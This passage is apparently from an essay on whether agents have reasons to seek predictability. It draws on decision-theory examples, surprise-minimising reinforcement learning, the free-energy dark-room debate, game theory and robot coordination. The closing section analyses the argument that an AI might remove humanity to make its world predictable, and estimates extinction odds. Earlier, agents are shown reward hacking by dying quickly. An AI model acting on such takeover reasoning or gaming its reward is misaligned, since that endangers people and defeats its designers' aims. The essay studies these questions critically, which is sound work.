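Suppose the courier has 100 deliveries again and thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.29. If she has to choose at the start, only the average of 0.15 matters, because each total changes in proportion to *p*. Preparing and stabilising tie at 9,800, and replanning gives 9,400.

If she could learn *p* first, she would replan when it was 0.01 and strengthen the bridge when it was 0.29. Her average would be (9,960 + 9,800)/2 = 9,880, so knowing *p* would be worth 80. She wouldn't prepare a fallback plan in either case. Preparing is among her best choices only while she doesn't know *p*, because it does fairly well in both cases.

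How much knowing *p* is worth depends on how far apart its possible values are. If *p* were equally likely to be 0.14 or 0.16, the average would be the same, but knowing which was right would be worth only 5. If the possible values were 0.05 and 0.10, knowing *p* would be worth nothing, since she would prepare a fallback plan in both cases.

So far the courier has had to choose before the first delivery, but she could also learn about *p* as she makes deliveries. In *Prevention and Precaution*, Courbage, Peter and colleagues use "precaution" only for measures taken while information is limited but may improve, and "prevention" for costly measures that reduce a risk. If *p* is either 0.01 or 0.29, the courier could start by replanning, strengthen the bridge if it closes within the first 15 days, and otherwise keep replanning to the end. The bridge would almost certainly close within that time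 if *p* were 0.29, but would have only a 14% chance of closing if *p* were 0.01. This rule gives her about 9,846 on average, 46 more than the best choice she could make at the start.

She may also learn the roads as she goes. The example assumes that every closed day requires a new search, because each parcel goes to a different address. If they all went to the same address, she could reuse the route she found on the first closed day. She would lose the extra 30 only once, so she would never have reason to spend 50 preparing a route in advance.

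### Stabilising and preparing as substitutes

Two precautions are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable. In the original example, strengthening the bridge saves the courier 40 on each closed day if she has no fallback plan, but only 10 if she has one. At *p* = 0.10, strengthening the bridge raises her total from 9,600 to 9,800 if she has no plan, but lowers it from 9,850 to 9,750 if she has already prepared one. A fallback plan is useless once the bridge can't close. If she couldn't prepare a plan, she would strengthen the bridge whenever *p* was more than 0.05, so a fallback plan that takes little to prepare can remove much of the incentive to stabilise.

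Economists use "self-protection" for lowering the probability of a loss and "self-insurance" for lowering its size. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) traces the standard model of self-protection to a 1972 article by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker. A risk-neutral agent weighs a loss by its expected value, which is its probability multiplied by its size, so reducing either the probability or the size makes it less worthwhile to reduce the other.

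Heinzel and Peter (2021), in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, prove a similar result for risk-averse people who pay now to reduce a later risk. Self-protection and self-insurance are substitutes if these people dislike uneven consumption over time at least as much as they dislike risk. Both precautions use money that people could spend now, and both improve their later prospects, which makes further improvement less valuable.

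An agent may still have reason to use both. Suppose the bridge is closed 40% of the time, and spending 200 on it reduces this to 10% instead of zero. The courier's totals are then:

| | Bridge as it is | Bridge strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback plan | 8,400 | 9,400 |
| Fallback plan | 9,550 | 9,650 |

Strengthening the bridge is worth 1,000 to her without a fallback plan and only 100 with one, but she does best with both. In the original example, she has no reason to use both because strengthening removes the whole risk. In *On the value of mitigation and contingency strategies*, Tomlin (2006) found another case where one strategy is enough. A risk-neutral firm can buy from a cheap supplier that sometimes fails or a more expensive one that doesn't. If the cheap supplier has unlimited capacity and the reliable one can't vary its output, the firm will use a single strategy against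 disruptions.

Risk aversion can favour preparing over stabilising when stabilising leaves some risk. Suppose a risk-averse courier has one delivery to make, which earns her 100 if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed, and the two are equally likely. For 4, she can either strengthen the bridge, which reduces the chance of closure to 40%, or prepare a route that earns her 68 if the bridge is closed. She earns 80 on average after costs whether she strengthens the bridge, prepares the route or does neither. If her utility for earning *x* is −1200/*x*, her expected utility is −16 if she does neither, about −15.6 with the route and about −16.1 with the stronger bridge. Strengthening is worst because the bridge may still close, leaving her with only 56. But if the same spending reduced the chance of closure from 20% to 10%, she would prefer strengthening the bridge to doing nothing.

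### What the example leaves out

So far the courier has faced only one hazard. Suppose the road beyond the bridge is also sometimes closed, never on the same day as the bridge, and that strengthening it would cost another 200. If each is closed 16% of the time, strengthening both gives her 9,600, and a fallback plan that avoids both gives her 9,630. When the bridge was the only hazard, strengthening it was slightly better. The fallback plan is now better because it covers both hazards, like the tent at the village fair, whereas she has to pay to remove each hazard separately.

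For many hazards, the agent also has to work out what to stabilise. In *Earthquake Scenario Reduction by Symmetry Reasoning*, Prestwich (2012) studies which roads to strengthen before an earthquake, assuming rescuers will then take the shortest route still open. In his example, every route starts on the same road, then the short route uses one more road and the detour uses two. Each road is 1 unit long and has an 80% chance of surviving. If no route is open, the journey counts as 3.5 units, much as if the rescuers had to use a helicopter.

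Guaranteeing that the shared road survives reduces the expected journey from about 2.49 units to 2.24. Guaranteeing a road on the detour saves only about 0.01 units, although both roads were equally likely to fail. It saves slightly more if the shared road is already safe, and nothing if the second road on the short route is already safe. Stabilising one thing can therefore make stabilising another more valuable if the agent needs both, and less valuable if one can replace the other.

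Prestwich also considers a network of 30 roads based on Istanbul's highways. Each road can survive or fail, so there are 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, combinations. For one journey, he found that only ten roads mattered and that he could group all the combinations into 26 cases. An agent that didn't notice such structure might use more resources deciding what to strengthen than it could save by strengthening it.

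Stabilising can also have side effects. If the stronger bridge attracted traffic that reduced the value of every delivery by 1, the courier's total would fall to 9,700. Strengthening the bridge would then be best only if *p* were more than 0.25.

Finally, the example assumes that a closed day is worse for her than an open one. If other couriers couldn't get across when the bridge was closed, customers might pay more for delivery. Suppose that, with a fallback plan, a closed day is worth 110 to her. Preparing then gives her 9,950 + 1,000*p*, which is always more than the 9,800 she would get by strengthening the bridge. If *p* is more than 0.05, she wouldn't want a stronger bridge even if someone else paid for it.

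## What trained agents and people do

The courier's reasons for strengthening the bridge are clear because the example specifies how much she values each kind of day. With trained agents and people, an observer often sees only the behaviour, and agents with very different reasons can behave alike. An agent may keep to predictable surroundings because its designers rewarded it for doing so. It may have some other goal and prefer predictable surroundings because it has to gather less information there. Or it may have learned what it likes and keep going back to it. Only the second of these agents has an instrumental incentive to seek predictability.

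### Predictability as the goal

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to keep their surroundings familiar. SMiRL stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". At each step *t* the agent's reward is

*r*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) = log *p*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>),

where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the new state and *p*<sub>*t*−1</sub> is a simple statistical model of the states the agent has already seen in that episode. In their version of the video game Tetris, for example, the model records how often each square of the board has held a block. If a square has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty adds log 0.9, or about −0.1, to the reward, and finding it full adds log 0.1, or about −2.3.

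Many of these agents played well, although they received no reward for it. In Tetris the agent eventually played almost perfectly, as well as an agent penalised for losing. In the shooting game Doom it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. When Berseth and colleagues rewarded agents for novelty instead, their scores in the games got worse over time and the humanoid jumped off the cliff.

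Berseth and colleagues also estimated the entropy of the states each agent visited, a measure of how unpredictable those states were. The table shows how much the entropy for some of the agents differed from that for an agent that acted at random. A negative figure means the states were more predictable.

| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-minimising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
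| Doom (*DefendTheLine*) | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | +5.8 |

In Tetris and Doom, an agent that acts at random meets about as much variety as one that seeks it, because blocks and fireballs keep arriving whatever the agent does, so keeping the world familiar takes skill. In Gravitar and Berzerk, an agent has to seek variety to find it, and Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly in most such games. In River Raid, the method made states no more predictable than random play did.

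The agents also found ways to stay predictable that the researchers didn't want. In Doom they learned to die as soon as possible, because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting position. The researchers had to make them invulnerable during training to prevent this. In Tetris an agent could lose quickly by piling the pieces into a single tower, so the researchers cleared the board after each loss but let the episode continue.

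An agent can accept surprise now to reduce surprise later. In a maze where enemies chased the agent, the doors to a safe room were in different places each time, so searching for them exposed the agent to surprise. The agent learned to search for them anyway, but only after the researchers added a separate reward for exploring.

The agents in these experiments were rewarded for predictability itself, so the results don't show that agents with other goals would also seek it. Berseth and colleagues came closer to testing this when they added the reward for familiarity to an ordinary task reward. The humanoid then learned to walk sooner and fell less often. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports that a similar addition made energy use steadier in a simulation of energy pricing.

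This kind of bonus can help an agent learn because it provides feedback at every step, not only when the agent falls over. Berseth and colleagues expected it to help on tasks where doing well also means avoiding unpredictable situations, such as keeping a robot from falling. It could do harm on other tasks. If the driver with two roads received a large enough bonus for steady traffic, she would support the council's plan and lose 20 a day on her original goal.

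### The dark room

SMiRL is partly inspired by the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that organisms persist by minimising a quantity called free energy. Free energy is never less than the surprise of what the organism senses. The surprise of an observation *o* is −log *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability of *o* under the organism's model of the world.

Critics ask why, in that case, animals don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012). The agents that died immediately in Doom had found something similar to a dark room.

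The usual reply is that observations are surprising only relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes *H*[*S*], which measures how varied an agent's states are, from *H*[*S*|*m*], which measures how surprising they are to an agent with model *m*. The model can include innate expectations, such as not being dehydrated. If a person's model gives a 1% probability to sitting in a dark room, each moment there has a surprise of −log<sub>2</sub> 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, however little happens. In a textbook review, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Lundh (2026) accepts this reply and repeats Friston's observation that some animals do live in caves.

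The reply works only if evidence does not easily change the expectation. SMiRL's model learns from the current episode. If an agent had spent 99 of the last 100 moments in the dark, the model would give darkness a probability of about 99%. The surprise of another dark moment would fall to about 0.01 bits, and the agent would have good reason to stay.

Sun and Firestone raise this difficulty in *The Dark Room Problem* with the example of thirst. According to the theory, a thirsty person drinks because she predicts that she is drinking and acts to make the prediction true. But she could remove the mismatch just as well by predicting that she won't drink, which may be easier than finding water. People who are fasting or on hunger strike do seem to revise the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty", which counts against the reply that nothing can revise it.

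Sun and Firestone also worry that predictions about oneself could explain any behaviour. For instance, one could say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare their worry with Noam Chomsky's criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing.

A short calculation supports the worry. Take any agent with a utility function *u* over a finite number of outcomes, and define

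*p*(*o*) = *e*<sup>*u*(*o*)</sup>/*Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of *e*<sup>*u*(*o*)</sup> over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of an outcome is then log *Z* − *u*(*o*). Since *Z* is the same whatever the agent does, minimising average surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. One can therefore describe every expected-utility maximiser with finitely many outcomes as minimising surprise, including the driver who wants the traffic to go on varying. She "expects" days worth 100 more than days worth 80.

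The free-energy principle also gives agents a reason to seek information, so it is more than this relabelling. In *Curious Inferences*, a reply to Sun and Firestone, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue that this reason follows from the mathematics when an agent minimises free energy over a long sequence of events. They also argue that different versions of the theory make different predictions about how agents leave dark rooms. Other accounts rely on preferences. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone discuss the suggestion that agents are biased towards predicting good outcomes, such as a full stomach. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* similarly includes preferences in the agent's model, so the agent may not expect to stay in a room even if the room is very predictable.

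On each of these accounts, the agent leaves the room because it is curious or prefers something else. Lundh is sympathetic to the theory but has difficulty following it when it redescribes what organisms value as what they believe is likely. Even if the theory is true, "minimising surprise" in this sense doesn't mean wanting surroundings that vary less.

### When information is costly

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, gave agents ordinary tasks but limited how much information they could use. Their agent turns each state *s* into a compressed description *z* and chooses its action *a* from the description alone. It also predicts the next description, *z*′, from the current one and the action. After the penalty, its reward is

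*r* − λ × [log φ(*z*′|*s*′) − log *m*(*z*′|*z*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward from the task and λ is the penalty per bit of information. φ is the probability that the agent describes the new state, *s*′, as *z*′, and *m* is the probability it had predicted for that description. The agent therefore loses reward only for information it couldn't predict.

For example, suppose there are four possible descriptions of what a driver will see next. If all four are equally likely, finding out which is correct takes 2 bits. If one has a probability of 90% and the others share the remaining 10% equally, it takes about 0.63 bits on average. With a penalty of 10 per bit, the agent would accept up to 13.7 less reward from the task to be in the more predictable situation.

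The agents behaved this way in a driving simulation. Those that could use only a little information overtook fewer cars and left a larger gap behind the car in front. An agent used more bits of information when it was within 15 metres of another car, and it could mostly avoid such situations by keeping more than 30 metres away.

With 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated walking robot trained with this method earned a total reward of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for the best alternative method and about 530 for methods that compressed each observation separately. Agents trained this way also did better than the alternatives when the researchers withheld some observations. A simulated four-legged robot that used few bits also did better than an unrestricted one when its body was heavier or the ground more slippery than in training.

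Eysenbach and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent loses if it stops observing its surroundings and relies on its own predictions. On average, it loses at most *R* × √(*C*/2), where *C* is the limit on the information the agent uses in an episode and *R* is the highest total reward that any course of events could bring. When *C* is 0.02, the loss is at most a tenth of *R*, but the result isn't useful when *C* is 2 or more. An agent that can do nearly as well without observing has little use for a contingency plan. Limiting the information an agent can use may therefore give it more reason to seek predictable situations and less reason to prepare for unpredictable ones.

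The agents that used few bits often earned less reward on the tasks they trained for, and Eysenbach and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove this drawback. These agents give something up for predictability, whereas the agents with random desires that Gallow studied showed a bias without giving anything up. Without a penalty for using information, they would have no reason to keep their distance. But the researchers chose the limit on information, so the experiments don't show how often agents face such a penalty in practice. The penalty also differs from the time and effort of planning, since it applies to each bit an agent uses, however quickly the agent thinks.

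Continuing research on making agents more predictable includes *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) and Young and Pugeault's method for making control programs less chaotic. Researchers would have less need for such methods if a task reward were usually enough to make an agent's behaviour predictable.

### Agents that only seem to like predictability

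An agent may appear to seek predictability even if it has no reason to want it. *It's Easy to Overestimate The Degree to which Agents Minimize Prediction Error*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that almost any agent will appear to seek predictability once it has learned its environment well. The agent repeats actions that have worked before, and these keep leading to the same kinds of situation. The commenter, for example, enjoys variety in food but often eats the same things because they particularly like certain foods.

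Suppose a man moves to a town with ten restaurants. He tries each one once, then alternates between the two he likes best. The entropy of his choices falls from log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits, to 1 bit, even if he doesn't care about familiarity. He can also predict his dinners much better than before, but only because he now knows the restaurants.

In reply to the comment, someone said that surprise is bad in itself, and that people enjoy it only when some part of the mind expects it and treats it as good. The commenter answered that this did not affect the main point, which was that competent agents, whatever they want, will do many things that one could explain as minimising prediction error.

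In Tetris, an agent rewarded for familiar boards and another penalized for losing played about equally well. Someone who saw only their scores couldn't tell which agent was rewarded for familiarity.

The argument has exceptions. An agent that seeks new experiences for their own sake won't settle into a routine, and Berseth and colleagues' novelty-seeking agents didn't. Young and Pugeault's control programs are another exception, since they were chaotic even though they had learned their tasks well. The argument is most convincing when an agent has found a few good options and its environment stays much the same.

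Repetitive behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a preference for predictability. Kirsh's experiments with coins and sticks are better evidence that people benefit from arranging their surroundings, because he compared people who could move things with people who couldn't.

### Telling the cases apart

An experimenter could distinguish these agents by offering them the driver's choice between steady traffic and varying roads with a perfect report. The experimenter would charge *k* for each report and gradually raise *k*.

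An agent that does not value predictability in itself and can use the report without effort should choose steady traffic once *k* is more than 20, because it gets 100 a day with the report and 80 in steady traffic. If using the report takes effort that reduces the value of the agent's day by 8, it should switch once *k* is more than 12. An agent that uses the report without effort but values steady traffic in itself, at 8 a day, should also switch at 12, so a further test is needed to tell these two agents apart.

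The experimenter could add a flickering roadside light that has no effect on the traffic, and let the agent give up a small amount of reward to make it shine steadily. An agent that wants its surroundings to be predictable has a reason to do this, while one that only wants to use less information can ignore the light.

| Agent | Price of the report at which it switches | Pays to steady the light |
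|---|---|---|
| Has only learned what it likes | 20 | No |
| Finds the report hard to use | 12 | No |
| Values steady surroundings in themselves | 12 | Yes |

Berseth and colleagues note that their agents' behaviour depends strongly on which observations are part of the state, so a SMiRL agent would also ignore the light if its state left the light out.

The agents would also need time to adjust whenever the penalty for getting information changed. A driver that learned to keep its distance when the penalty was high might keep doing so after the penalty was removed, and an experimenter who tested the driver too soon would mistake a habit for a goal.

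A similar test could show whether an agent prepares fallback plans for a reason. The experimenter would vary how likely the main plan is to fail, or how much preparation would help, without mentioning preparation in the instructions. An agent that follows the preparation rule would adjust its preparations to these changes. Language models may also list alternatives out of habit, because such lists are common in their training text, and a model doing so would keep listing them even when they were useless.

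### Choosing between gambling rooms

People can also seem to want predictability when they actually want control. *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments* (Norton and Liljeholm) studied control by having students gamble in a brain scanner, with a chance to win real money. In each round, a student chose one of two rooms, then played the two slot machines in it several times. The machines gave out tokens of three colours, and each colour was worth a certain amount of money.

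In some rooms, both machines had the same chances, for example 70% red and 30% green. In others, one machine gave 70% red and 30% green while the other gave 70% blue and 30% green. Norton and Liljeholm measure this difference with what they call instrumental divergence,

½ Σ *P*<sub>1</sub>(*o*) log<sub>2</sub>(*P*<sub>1</sub>(*o*)/*P*\*(*o*)) + ½ Σ *P*<sub>2</sub>(*o*) log<sub>2</sub>(*P*<sub>2</sub>(*o*)/*P*\*(*o*)),

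summed over the colours *o*. *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> are the chances for the two machines, and *P*\* is the average of the two. The result is 0 for a room with identical machines and 0.7 bits for the room with different ones. The term has nothing to do with Gallow's paper *Instrumental Divergence*, whose title is a play on "instrumental convergence".

If red and blue tokens are worth $2 and green ones $1, every machine pays $1.70 on average. Each machine's outcome also has the same entropy, about 0.88 bits. A student who cared only about money and how predictable each machine was would have no reason to prefer either room.

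Earlier experiments by Liljeholm and her colleagues found that students tended to prefer the room with different machines. They showed no such preference when a computer would alternate between the machines for them, even though they would have seen the same variety of colours. This suggests they wanted to be able to choose what happened.

Norton and Liljeholm found that they could better explain the choices of their 26 students by adding a value for instrumental divergence to the expected money. Their paper *Neural Substrates Mediating the Utility of Instrumental Divergence* reports a version with 20 students. When a room with real control was available, the model that valued control gave the students' actual choices an average probability of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for the model with money alone. But its advantage wasn't statistically significant on a measure that penalises extra adjustable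 numbers (*p* = 0.14).

The room with more control is also less predictable to an onlooker. An onlooker who thinks the student is equally likely to play either machine has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the next token in the room with identical machines, and 1.58 bits in the room with more control. The difference is the instrumental divergence. The student knows which machine she will play, so her own uncertainty is 0.88 bits in both rooms. These experiments therefore show that people prefer control when each machine's outcome stays equally predictable, not that they prefer predictability.

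Norton and Liljeholm suggest that control may have value in itself, because people need it whenever their wants change. But the experiment also gave the students an instrumental reason to want it, since the value of the tokens sometimes changed after they had chosen a room. Suppose there is an equal chance that red rises to $3 and blue falls to $1, or the reverse. In a room where both machines give mostly red, a student averages either $2.40 or $1.00 a play, so her expected winnings are still $1.70. In the room with different machines, she can always pick the better one and average $2.40.

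Choosing that room for this reason is like wanting two roads whose traffic varies when you have a perfect traffic report. Norton and Liljeholm's models leave out this gain because they calculate each room's value from the most recent token values. If the experiment were changed so that the values stayed fixed and the students knew this, the instrumental reason would disappear. Students who still chose the room with different machines would show either a final preference for control or a habit from ordinary life, where what they want changes.

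## Predictability among rivals and partners

The slot machines in the gambling experiment paid out at fixed rates, whatever the students planned. But people may change what they do because of what they expect someone else to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down. The rock's weight and the slope are much the same whatever the kicker intends, but a person who sees the kick coming may dodge it or hit back. When others respond like this, an agent can lose by being predictable, though it would still gain by predicting them.

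### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them at the same time. Ben wins Ann's penny if the two match, and she wins his if they don't. If Ann shows heads with probability 0.7, Ben can show heads every time and win 70% of the rounds, so she loses an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 pennies a round. In general, if she shows heads with probability *p* and Ben knows this, he can win with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*). This is lowest when *p* is 0.5. Knowing her policy then doesn't help him, because he wins half the rounds whatever he does.

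Ann also has to avoid patterns. If she alternates between heads and tails, she plays heads half the time, but Ben can win every round once he notices.

Playing at random protects Ann, but it stops her from exploiting Ben's habits. If he shows heads 70% of the time, she can win 70% of the rounds by always showing tails, but only half by tossing her coin. But always showing tails makes her predictable, and Ben may notice and switch to tails. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes the same choice in rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who picks each option a third of the time, but most people look for patterns in their opponent's play instead.

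An expected-utility maximiser has a reason to randomise only if someone might anticipate its choice. If Ann thinks Ben is equally likely to show heads or tails whatever she does, heads, tails and a coin toss are all worth the same to her. Tossing the coin helps if Ben can predict how she makes her choices, as the predictor could in *Pay for Ignorance*, but not how the coin will land.

*Mixed Strategies and the Indifference Principle* points out that firms also randomise the timing of sales, and that tax authorities randomise which returns they audit. Suppose cheating on a tax return saves 20 if nobody audits it and costs 80 if somebody does. If the chance of an audit is *q*, cheating gains 20(1 − *q*) − 80*q* = 20 − 100*q* on average, so it doesn't pay when *q* is more than 0.2. An authority that audits a random quarter of all returns therefore gives everyone a reason to be honest, which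 makes taxpayers more predictable. If it announced in advance which quarter it would audit, the other taxpayers could cheat safely.

### The fugitive and the three bridges

In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has to cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10% risk from falling rocks, and the third a 20% risk from cobras. If nobody is chasing him, he should take the safe bridge. But suppose he is a fugitive, and a pursuer with a gun will be waiting at the far end of one bridge. If she can predict that he will take the safe bridge, she will wait there and he will certainly die.

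Suppose both care only about whether he survives, and either risk would kill him. If the pursuer waits at the three bridges with probabilities *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and *y*<sub>3</sub>, his chances of surviving are 1 − *y*<sub>1</sub>, 0.9(1 − *y*<sub>2</sub>) and 0.8(1 − *y*<sub>3</sub>). She does best to make these equal by waiting at the safe bridge about 40% of the time, the rocky one 34% and the one with cobras 26%. He then survives about 59.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, his best policy is to use the safe bridge least, about 30% of the time, the rocky one 33% and the one with cobras 37%.

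He would still benefit from a more predictable river. If someone cleared the loose rocks, making the second bridge as safe as the first, his chance of surviving would rise to 61.5%. He would gain much more from predicting the pursuer. If a lookout could secretly tell him where she was waiting, he would survive about 96% of the time. He also doesn't have to be uncertain about his own behaviour, because he could roll dice the night before to choose a bridge and then know where he would cross without her knowing.

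### Making things complicated on purpose

An agent sometimes gains by making the situation harder for everyone to predict, which Sotala treats as an exception to his claim that agents will simplify their environments. For example, losing Go players sometimes complicate the game, partly to make it harder for their opponents to work out and partly in the hope of getting lucky.

A losing player can have good reason to complicate the game even if both players find the complications equally hard, because a larger role for luck can improve his chance of winning. Suppose the final margin follows a normal distribution, and he expects to lose by 10 points with a standard deviation of 5. He has about a 2% chance of winning. If a wild attack raises the standard deviation to 20, his chance rises to 31%. Even if the attack is unsound, so that he expects to lose by 12 points, his chance is still 27%. The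 player who is ahead has the opposite incentive and should keep the game simple.

Confusing the opponent works best for the player who is better at handling complexity. Suppose two players both handle a simple position perfectly, but in a complicated one the stronger player finds the right move 80% of the time and the weaker player 50%. Complicating the position leads both to make mistakes, but it helps the stronger player because the weaker one makes more. Sotala says that an AI system that handled complexity better than its competitors would similarly have an incentive to maintain or increase that complexity.

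Some chess programs can be set to seek complexity against weaker opponents. *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler* describes a feature of Leela that lets a user specify how much weaker the opponent is. Leela then looks for sharper play to suit the difference. An opponent rated 400 points lower would score only about 9% on average, so the extra risk is usually acceptable. The feature shows complexity serving the goal of winning, but users choose the setting, so it isn't an example of an agent discovering the incentive by itself.

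A commenter on Sotala's post added the examples of encryption, lying and the ink that squids squirt at attackers, which can confuse an adversary without making things much harder for the agent itself. Someone with the key to an encrypted message, for instance, can still read it easily. An agent that can use such methods has less reason to complicate surroundings that it also has to understand.

### Being easy to plan around

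Being predictable is often useful among partners. If other people know what an agent will do, they can plan around it, and some of their plans may help the agent. But the direct benefit of planning goes to them, so the agent has an instrumental incentive to be predictable only if their response serves its own goal.

Suppose a woman sells fruit at a Saturday market. Each of her customers gains 5 by buying from her but loses 3 by making the trip, so they come only if the chance that she will be there is more than 60%. If they come, she takes in 80. Going to the market costs her 20 on half the Saturdays and 100 on the other half, when she could be using her van for something else. If she goes only on the cheap Saturdays, nobody comes, because she is there only half the time. If she goes every week, she gains 60 or loses 20, for an average of 20. She therefore has reason to go even on days when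 she will lose money, but she can skip some of them. If she goes on every cheap Saturday and two out of five expensive ones, she is there 70% of the time, so customers still come, and she averages 26.

### Robots that avoid surprising one another

Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, gave robots a direct incentive to be predictable. When robots share a space, the computation needed to plan all their paths together can grow exponentially with the number of robots. It is easier for each robot to predict where the others will go and plan around them, but this ignores the fact that the others are also predicting where it will go. Chiva Gil and colleagues therefore had each robot apply its prediction model to itself, to estimate what the others expected of it. The robot then chose a plan with a low value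 of

Σ [*J*<sub>*k*</sub> + γ<sup>*k*</sup> × λ × KL(*q*<sub>*k*</sub>‖*p*<sub>*k*</sub>)], summed over the steps *k* of the plan.

*J*<sub>*k*</sub> is the ordinary cost of a step, *q*<sub>*k*</sub> is a narrow probability distribution around the robot's planned position, and *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the distribution the others would predict. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ. For example, if both are normal with a standard deviation of one metre, the divergence is 2 when the robot plans to be two metres from where the others expect it, and 8 when it plans to be four metres away. λ sets how much predictability matters, and γ reduces the penalty for later steps, because the others will have updated their predictions by then.

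In one test, robots at the corners of a square had to swap places with the robots opposite. This goes smoothly if they all pass on the left or all pass on the right, but four robots choosing at random would agree only one time in eight. The penalty gave them a reason to follow whichever side the model predicted, which Chiva Gil and colleagues call a "soft social convention".

According to the abstract, the method produces lower-cost paths and reduces planning effort. The results include no figure for path cost, but they do include acceleration, turning and distance travelled. Planning effort here means how much a robot's planned path changes from one moment to the next, not computing time. The table compares robots with no penalty to robots with λ = 5.

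| Test | Planning effort | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical swap | 2.12 → 0.50 | Average acceleration 0.209 → 0.043 m/s² |
| Asymmetrical swap | 0.88 → 0.19 | Average acceleration 0.196 → 0.112 m/s² |
| Double crossing | 0.97 → 0.31 | Average acceleration 0.249 → 0.125 m/s² |
| T-junction | 1.37 → 2.51 | Deadlocks 30% → 0; distance 30 → 47 m |
| Merging lanes | 2.08 → 3.32 | Deadlocks 73% → 0; distance 47 → 70 m |

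Planning effort fell by more than two-thirds in the three swapping tasks but rose in both traffic tests. Chiva Gil and colleagues explain that the predictions didn't always follow the road, so the penalty pushed cars off their intended path and the cars had to keep correcting course. Cars stuck in a deadlock may also have had little reason to change their plans, which would make planning effort without the penalty misleadingly low. The penalty ended the deadlocks, which is clearer evidence of better coordination.

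In a final test, one simulated car drove among recordings of human drivers. Without the penalty, it crashed in 27% to 87% of runs, depending on the scene. With λ set to 75, it never crashed, though in two of the four scenes it didn't get as far. The recorded drivers couldn't respond to the car, so being easier to plan around can't have helped it. Chiva Gil and colleagues think the penalty made the car drive more like the people in the model's training data, which kept the model's predictions of the other drivers accurate.

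Too much predictability can defeat an agent's purpose. In another experiment, an observer initially thought a robot was 70% likely to be heading for the wrong one of two goals. When λ was 20 or more, the robot matched the observer's expectations so closely that it confirmed the mistake and never reached its real goal. Predictable agents may also be easy to exploit. A car that always gives way helps its partners, but it also lets a rival push in front.

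### The argument for removing other agents

If other agents are hard to predict, an agent could make its world more predictable by removing them. Gallow found that random goals favour acts that leave less to chance, and a reader argued to him that a maximiser with random goals should therefore be biased towards removing other agents, including humans.

Thomas Hobbes gave a related argument that doesn't depend on random goals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, one neighbour helps another build a house, and the owner then breaks a promise to help in return. The helper has reason to take the house, so the owner has to spend time and resources on keeping watch, and could save them by striking first. Each can foresee the other's reasoning, so even a slight suspicion of cheating might lead them to fight.

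Gallow doubts that a future without humanity would be more predictable. Another reader similarly pointed out that people often behave predictably. People also make other things predictable, for example by maintaining dams and running trains to a timetable. But a sufficiently capable agent could maintain whatever it wanted to keep. Gallow's doubt is a good reason to ask for evidence that people make history less predictable overall, but it doesn't refute that claim.

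Gallow argues that removing people might leave a lot to chance even if the world would be more predictable afterwards, because the agent's plan would have to depend on how those people responded. Suppose history could go in 1,000 equally likely ways if the agent leaves people alone, and in only ten once they are gone. If the struggle to remove them could go in *m* equally likely ways, removing them leads to 10*m* possible histories, so it leaves less to chance only if *m* is less than 100. People defending themselves would have reason to be unpredictable, as Ann does, so *m* could be very large.

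This reply is less convincing over long periods. Suppose each further century with people multiplies the number of possible histories by ten, and the number stops growing once people are gone. The limit on *m* then rises from 100 to 1,000 after one more century, and to 10,000 after two. The struggle happens only once, so over a long enough future the answer depends on whether the world would be more predictable without people.

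Gallow's warning that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely" applies here too. Suppose an agent has a hundred acts to choose from, and the one that removes humanity has twice the ‖*P*‖ of each of the others. Under his assumptions, the agent chooses it about 11% of the time, compared with 0.9% for each other act. The agent probably won't remove humanity, but an 11% chance of extinction would still be very serious. The result also depends on how many acts would remove humanity. If ten would, and each has the larger ‖*P*‖, the agent chooses one of them about two-thirds of the time.

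Random agents' tendency to keep their options open could bias them for or against getting rid of people. Gallow suggests that other agents force one to make more decisions, so a future without people might contain fewer choices. But people might also switch the agent off, which would leave it with no choices. He says he has no sense of which bias would be larger in real decisions.

### A reason that comes from planning costs

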